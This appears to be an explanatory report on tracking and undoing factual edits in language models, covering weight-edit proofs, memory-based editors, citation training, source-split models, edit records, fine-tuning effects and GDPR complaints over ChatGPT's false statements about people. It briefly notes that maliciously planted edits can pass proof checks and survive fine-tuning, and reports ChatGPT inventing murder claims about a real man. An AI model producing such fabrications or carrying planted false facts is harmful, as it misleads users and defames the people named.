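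Computation is the main obstacle for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving a full training run as too computationally demanding to be practical for transformers. Its system proves something narrower about the finished checkpoint, such as its loss on a given text, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. Generating a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second for a sequence of 512 tokens. These times come from benchmarks of the individual operations the system covers, so a complete audit could take longer. If each article needed its own 131-second proof, 1,000 articles would take about 36 hours.

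A newspaper could use such a system to get a score for how well the model predicts its article, without seeing the weights. The developer couldn't make up the score or calculate it with a different model. But the newspaper would still have to judge from the score whether the article's effect is gone, so the proof would have all the weaknesses of membership inference.

Some special processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying the code and its inputs. The program runs at close to normal speed, which makes this method more realistic than a cryptographic proof for a long training run. However, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken its protection. The signed statement has the same limits as a cryptographic proof, because it doesn't show why the developer chose those inputs.

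Proofs are also less informative when the procedure is approximate. A developer could prove that NPO ran for the agreed number of steps on the agreed forget set, but that proof would be just as valid for the Qwen3 model that NPO left far too close to the forgotten answers in Lu, Pan and colleagues' tests. A guarantee that the method works has to come from elsewhere. Xu and colleagues describe one such guarantee, certified removal, which is a mathematical assurance that the changed model can't be told apart from one that never trained on the data. Thudi and colleagues point out that even this needs an audit to confirm that the developer used the certified method.

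### Proving an edit

The same tools could in principle verify an edit, which takes much less computation than a training run. For the chancellor edit, a developer would commit to the old and new weights and to the request (Germany, chancellor, Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz). The proof would show that the new matrix equals the old one plus the update that ROME computes for this request, and that no other weights changed. The second part would rule out a hidden edit made at the same time.

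Such a proof, if signed and given a trusted timestamp, would supply much of the change record that the weights lack, so nobody would need to reconstruct the edit from the weight matrix.

The krypton edit would pass the same check, because the proof shows only that ROME ran correctly on the request, which it also does when the request is false. A developer could include a commitment to the parliamentary record of Merz's election as evidence. That would show which document the developer relied on and prevent anyone from swapping it later, but a person would still have to read the document to see whether it supports the new answer.

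## Correcting facts with their sources on record

Suppose a biographical dictionary says that Marie Curie discovered krypton. A language model learned from the dictionary in training, and a developer later used the dictionary as a source for several edits to the model. Then the publisher retracts the entry. The developer has to find every fact in the model that depends on the entry, change those with no other support, and be able to undo the changes if the retraction proves wrong.

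When a document is retracted, a developer whose database has a column for sources can find the affected rows with one query and use the log to reverse any change. When the facts are only in a model's weights, the developer struggles to find the affected ones, because source tracing finds the documents behind a given answer rather than all the answers that depend on a given document. The developer could estimate the document's influence on the answers to a long list of questions, but would find only facts covered by those questions. Changing a known fact is easier, although most of the facts that follow from it stay unchanged. Undoing the change requires the old weights, or the difference between the old and new weights, and the edited model contains neither.

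Several designs avoid the problem by keeping facts, or the effects of particular training data, in a separate place that a developer can label with a source.

### Memories outside the weights

The simplest design for correcting facts with their sources on record leaves the model unchanged and stores each edit as an entry in a separate memory. *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes SERAC, a system that works this way. A classifier decides whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second model answers using the most relevant entry; otherwise, the original model answers. A developer could add a source field to each entry, search for a source, such as a dictionary, and delete the entries it supported. Restoring those entries would undo the deletion.

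GRACE stores internal vectors instead of text. According to *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), GRACE keeps a codebook of keys taken from the edited questions. When a new question produces a vector close enough to a key, GRACE replaces that vector with the one stored for that key, and the model continues from there.

WISE, their own method, copies the second MLP matrix of one fairly late layer and edits only the copy. For each question, it then chooses between the original matrix *W* and the copy *W′*, using the copy if

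$$\|a\,(W' - W)\|_2 > \varepsilon$$

where *a* is the vector entering the matrix and ε is the smallest value of the left-hand side for any edited question. The edits barely change the output for an unrelated question, so that question should go to the original matrix.

The table shows scores after 1,000 consecutive edits to LLaMA-2-7B, using questions from zsRE. DEFER is a method modelled on SERAC.

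| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| MEMIT, in batches | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DEFER | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GRACE keeps nearly all edits but almost never applies them to rephrased questions. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the new wording fails to match any key, which would leave the model to answer from its unedited weights. A user could then get "radium" or "krypton" depending on the wording, because the memory and the weights hold different answers. Missed matches may not fully explain the result, since the unedited model scored 0.36 on this dataset, well above GRACE's 0.08.

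WISE handles rephrasing much better, and it adds only 0.64% to the number of weights and slows answers by about 3%. However, Hossain and Kagal found that its edits did not take effect while the model was generating text, so its scores may be too favorable.

WISE is also worse at keeping facts separate. To fit many edits into one copy, it divides them into groups, trains each group on a random part of the matrix, and merges the results. Merging discards some of the changes and averages others, so no part of the merged matrix belongs to the dictionary alone. The developer can delete the entire copy, which restores the original model exactly, but must then redo every edit that came from a good source.

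A variant keeps several copies and picks one for each question, so a developer could give each source its own copy. After 3,000 edits, the variant scored 0.73 on average. It would have scored 0.82 if it had always picked the right copy. It slowed answers by about 7%.

### Retrieval with citations

With retrieval, the model doesn't need to store the fact. When a user asks a question, a search program finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt, and the model answers with citations. After the retraction, the developer deletes the dictionary entry from the collection. If the system logs its citations, the developer can look up which past answers cited the entry.

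Deleting the entry doesn't remove anything the model learned from it in training. The model might still answer "krypton" and cite another page about Curie. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* identifies the major limitation of retrieval as the lack of any guarantee that the model relied on the passage it cites. One way to check is to remove the passage and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the passage to produce it, though the passage may still support the answer.

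A standard retrieval system also uses about 130 times as many input tokens per question as a model that cites from memory, according to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Cite Pretrain*. When they varied the quality of the search, citing from memory worked better with poor search results and retrieval worked better with good ones. Systems that combined both generally did best.

### Models trained to name their sources

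For a model to cite its sources from memory, a developer has to put document identifiers into the training text. *Source-Aware Training* tested this with a model of 1.1 billion weights and 100,000 artificial documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. Each document had an identifier built from the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The model first trained on all the documents, then learned to answer questions and give the identifier using half of them, and was tested on the other half.

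Adding the identifier once, at the end of a document, didn't work, apparently because the model learned to associate it with the whole document rather than with any single fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly and named the right document first for 47.3% of those. Repeating the identifier increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single identifier was enough if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it, but that makes every answer longer.

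Huang and colleagues found that repeating the identifier barely helped with real documents, which state facts in many different ways. They used titles as identifiers and had another language model write extra training questions, a method they call "active indexing". Some questions named a title and asked for facts from that document. Others asked about facts from several documents and required the titles in the answer. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct, and its first three rows are for Qwen2.5-7B.

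| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | New documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title at the end | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Active indexing | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to cite | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Active indexing is a large improvement, but more than two thirds of the citations were still wrong. The scores for papers and new documents may be a little low, because only the document from which the question was written counted as correct. The program restricted the model to titles in the collection, so even a wrong citation names a real document.

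The extra questions came to 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as much text as the documents. In a separate test on the new documents, Huang and colleagues went up to 16 times, and accuracy was still rising. In that test, 46.7% of citations were correct overall, and about 40% even when the title gave little clue to the content, so the model is not just guessing titles from the question.

When a source is retracted, a developer needs to find the facts the model learned from it, and asking questions that start from the source's title comes close to doing this. For example, the developer could ask the model what a retracted dictionary entry states and use the answers as a list of facts to check. The list would probably be incomplete, because the link from title to fact is stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned.

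A correct citation also doesn't show that the cited document caused the answer. Training rewards the model for naming a document that entails the answer, whether or not that document influenced it.

### Models split by source

Another approach controls which weights each document can affect. In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, starting from the last checkpoint before the document was added. With 20 equal parts and frequent checkpoints, this takes on average about a fortieth of the original computation. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a severe disadvantage for a language model.

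*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reduces this handicap by giving all the parts a common base, a model with 7 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner copies the model's MLP layers and trains the copy, called an expert, on their own data, while the public model's weights stay fixed. For every token, a router scores the experts and combines the outputs of the highest-scoring ones. Each expert has its own row in the router's matrix, so a developer can remove or restore an expert without any training, by deleting its weights and row or putting them back.

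FlexOlmo, using public text and seven other sources, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. A smaller test with four sources included a conventional model trained on all the data together. FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while the conventional model scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. Keeping the sources apart therefore lowers performance somewhat. It also increases the computation needed for each answer, and a version with three experts needed 2.5 times as much as an ordinary 7-billion-weight model.

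When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on other tasks. They describe removal as complete, which is true if the router's rows come only from each owner's separate training. An optional step weakens this slightly by retraining the router on public text that a classifier picked for its resemblance to the private data. The remaining rows could then still reflect what the deleted data looked like.

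The larger difficulty is that a retraction usually concerns one document. The news expert trained on 50 billion tokens, and the developer can't remove one article from it without retraining the expert or losing all the other news. If public web pages repeat a claim, it would also survive the removal, as it would in a retrained model.

### A change record for a weight edit

Most models have none of these features, but a developer who edits the weights directly can still keep a separate record of each edit. The record for the chancellor edit might look like this.

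| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | Germany, chancellor |
| Old and new object | Olaf Scholz → Friedrich Merz |
| Evidence | Parliamentary record of the vote on 6 May 2025 |
| Author and reviewer | The person who made the edit and the person who checked the evidence |
| Date | 7 May 2025 |
| Method | ROME, with the layer, prompts, settings and random seed |
| Model version | A code computed from the weights before and after the edit |
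| Weight difference | The update added to the matrix |
| Last test | Questions asked, answers given, and the model version tested |

The weight difference from a ROME edit takes up little space. The edited matrix in GPT-J has 16,384 by 4,096 entries, or about 268 megabytes at four bytes each. The update is rank-one, so it can be stored as one column and one row, which together have 20,480 numbers and take up about 82 kilobytes. An AlphaEdit or MEMIT batch takes up more space.

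With this record, the developer can search the evidence field for the retracted dictionary and find every edit that relied on it. The search won't find facts the model learned from the dictionary in training, because no one recorded those.

### When the record goes out of date

The record describes the model at the time of the edit, but developers often fine-tune the model afterwards for other purposes. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef et al., 2025) tested how well edits survive this in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions.

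| Model and editing method | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but the effect varied by model, and full fine-tuning left the edits in GPT-J almost intact. A developer can't predict from the record which edits will survive. Malicious edits may also survive when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model.

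When fine-tuning erases an edit, the model doesn't necessarily return to its old answer. In one example, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. That answer would match neither the old nor the new object in the change record.

Some failed edits also began to work after fine-tuning. A model edited to give English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" afterward. Cheng and colleagues think that edits in the same batch can conflict, for instance when one raises the probability of "English" and another lowers it. Fine-tuning may erase the second edit and let the first take effect.

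Facts from ordinary training are more durable than edited ones. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on four kinds of task. The model kept about 80% of a sample of its original facts both before and after fine-tuning, but it lost many more of the edited ones. When they fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40 of 48, leaving the edited layer unchanged, the edits lasted as well as the original facts.

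Cheng and colleagues got a different result with AlphaEdit on Llama 2. After 1,000 CounterFact edits, fine-tuning all the layers lowered the success rate from 100% to 90.6%. Fine-tuning only the unedited layers lowered it to 60.3%, not much better than the 57.8% from fine-tuning only the edited ones. They suggest that training fewer layers forces a larger change in each. The two studies used different models and editing methods, and Wen and Zhang edited only 50 facts. Developers therefore can't rely on freezing the edited layers to keep a record accurate, and they need to retest after fine-tuning as well as after later edits.

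### Undoing one edit among many

If the weights haven't changed since an edit, subtracting the saved weight difference restores the old matrix, apart from rounding error. After further edits, subtracting it may not fully undo the first edit, because the later updates were computed from weights that included that edit.

The earlier two-by-two example shows how. The original matrix was the identity, and the first edit made the key (1, 0) return (0, 1) by adding an update *A*. As a side effect, the key (0.6, 0.8) came to return (0, 1.4). Suppose a second ROME edit now makes that key return (1, 0). Subtracting *A* from the result gives

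$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.16&-0.12\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.6&0.8\\-0.84&-0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

The first key should return its original value, (1, 0), but returns (1.6, −0.84). The second should still return (1, 0) but returns (1.6, −0.6). Subtraction has failed to restore the first fact and has damaged the second edit, because the second update included a correction for the side effect of the first, and this correction remains after *A* is removed.

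If the two keys had no overlap, subtraction would have undone the edit exactly. Real keys often overlap a little, so the error from undoing one edit may be small after a few more edits and large after thousands. Cheng and colleagues measured whether edits survive later training, but their results don't show how large this error becomes in practice. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. If it has already cancelled an edit, subtracting the saved difference pushes the model too far the other way.

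A safer method is to restore a checkpoint from before the retracted edit and redo all the later edits. This requires storing the checkpoint and keeping a complete record of the later requests and settings. Any fine-tuning since then also has to be repeated, which may take far more compute than the edits.

### Errors that spread into new training data

A retracted claim can also return through text that the model produced. Suppose a chatbot with the krypton error writes thousands of study guides, and its developer trains the next version on them. Removing the dictionary from the training data would then leave the claim in the study guides.

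*When Unlearning Fails* (Ding, Huang and Dong, 2026) studies this problem in networks of robots. Each robot acts using a shared model, keeps recordings of its successful attempts, and trains on them. A server combines the robots' updates into the next version of the model. If someone asks for data to be deleted, the robots may already have made new recordings influenced by that data.

Their server keeps a ledger of which model version was in use when, which robots took part in each training round, and how much each one counted. It doesn't need the recordings themselves. The version that first trained on the deleted data gets an influence score γ of 1, and later versions get

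$$\gamma_{t+1} = (1-\beta_t)\,\gamma_t + \beta_t\,\bar\gamma_t$$

where β is the relative size of the round's update and γ̄ is the average influence score of the data used in it. A recording's score is 0.6 times the score of the version that produced it. The system leaves recordings with scores of 0.15 or more out of training and gives less weight to those between 0.05 and 0.15. If every later round used only clean data and β were 0.5, recordings from successive versions would score 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.075. The first three groups would be left out.

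In simulations with five robots and a model of a billion weights, Ding and colleagues measured how much of the deleted behavior returned over the eight rounds after deletion, where 1 means all of it. When they deleted one robot's data, the average was 0.80 after retraining on the remaining data and 0.12 with the ledger method. A network never trained on the deleted data scored 0.16. Retraining failed because the remaining data was a product of the deleted data. The ledger method also lowered the success rate on other tasks to 40.5%, compared with 56.2% after retraining.

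The ledger's ranking was barely better than chance at finding the affected recordings, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A test that examined each recording separately scored 0.80. The method worked mainly because it left out almost everything recorded after the deleted data first entered training. For a language model, a developer could use a similar ledger to identify which generated texts date from after the error, but someone would still have to read or search them to find the claim about krypton.

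### Accuracy and erasure in European law

When a fact concerns a living person, European law may require the provider to correct it. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*, a statement by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, lists the relevant duties in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, and they can also ask for false information to be deleted. Under Article 15, companies must be able to show what data they hold about a person and where it came from. The regulation's wording covers any *available* information about the source, so a provider that kept no record might argue that it has nothing to disclose.

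These duties cover a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that authorities should judge each case partly by how likely someone is to extract personal data from the model. The experiments on FlexOlmo illustrate how extraction of training data can be measured. Given the first 32 tokens of a document from the mathematics data, the model closely reproduced the text in 0.7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never trained on that data.

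noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), noyb said that OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date because correction wasn't possible, and had disclosed nothing about the data's sources.

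A birthday is a fact with a single subject, relation and object, and ROME could already edit facts of this kind in 2022. In that narrow sense, "not possible" was too strong, although no editing method could have guaranteed the right date in every conversation. The demand for a source is harder to meet, because if ChatGPT was guessing, as models often do about facts they haven't learned, there may have been no document that stated the wrong date.

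The case has moved slowly. *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, noyb's page on the complaint, records that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement in May 2024 and decided in September that the case was not Austria's alone to handle. The Irish authority passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik filed a similar complaint in Poland in August 2023. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI had also refused his corrections, and that the Polish investigation was still open when noyb filed in Austria.

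A more serious case began in March 2025, after Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that ChatGPT said he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. ChatGPT had invented the murders but correctly gave the number and gender of his children and his home town. OpenAI later updated its model to correct the claim. noyb wants the authorities to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model. These measures could stop the answer without establishing where the true details came from or whether anything false remains in the weights. The Irish authority has led the case since June 2025, and it was still pending in late January 2026.
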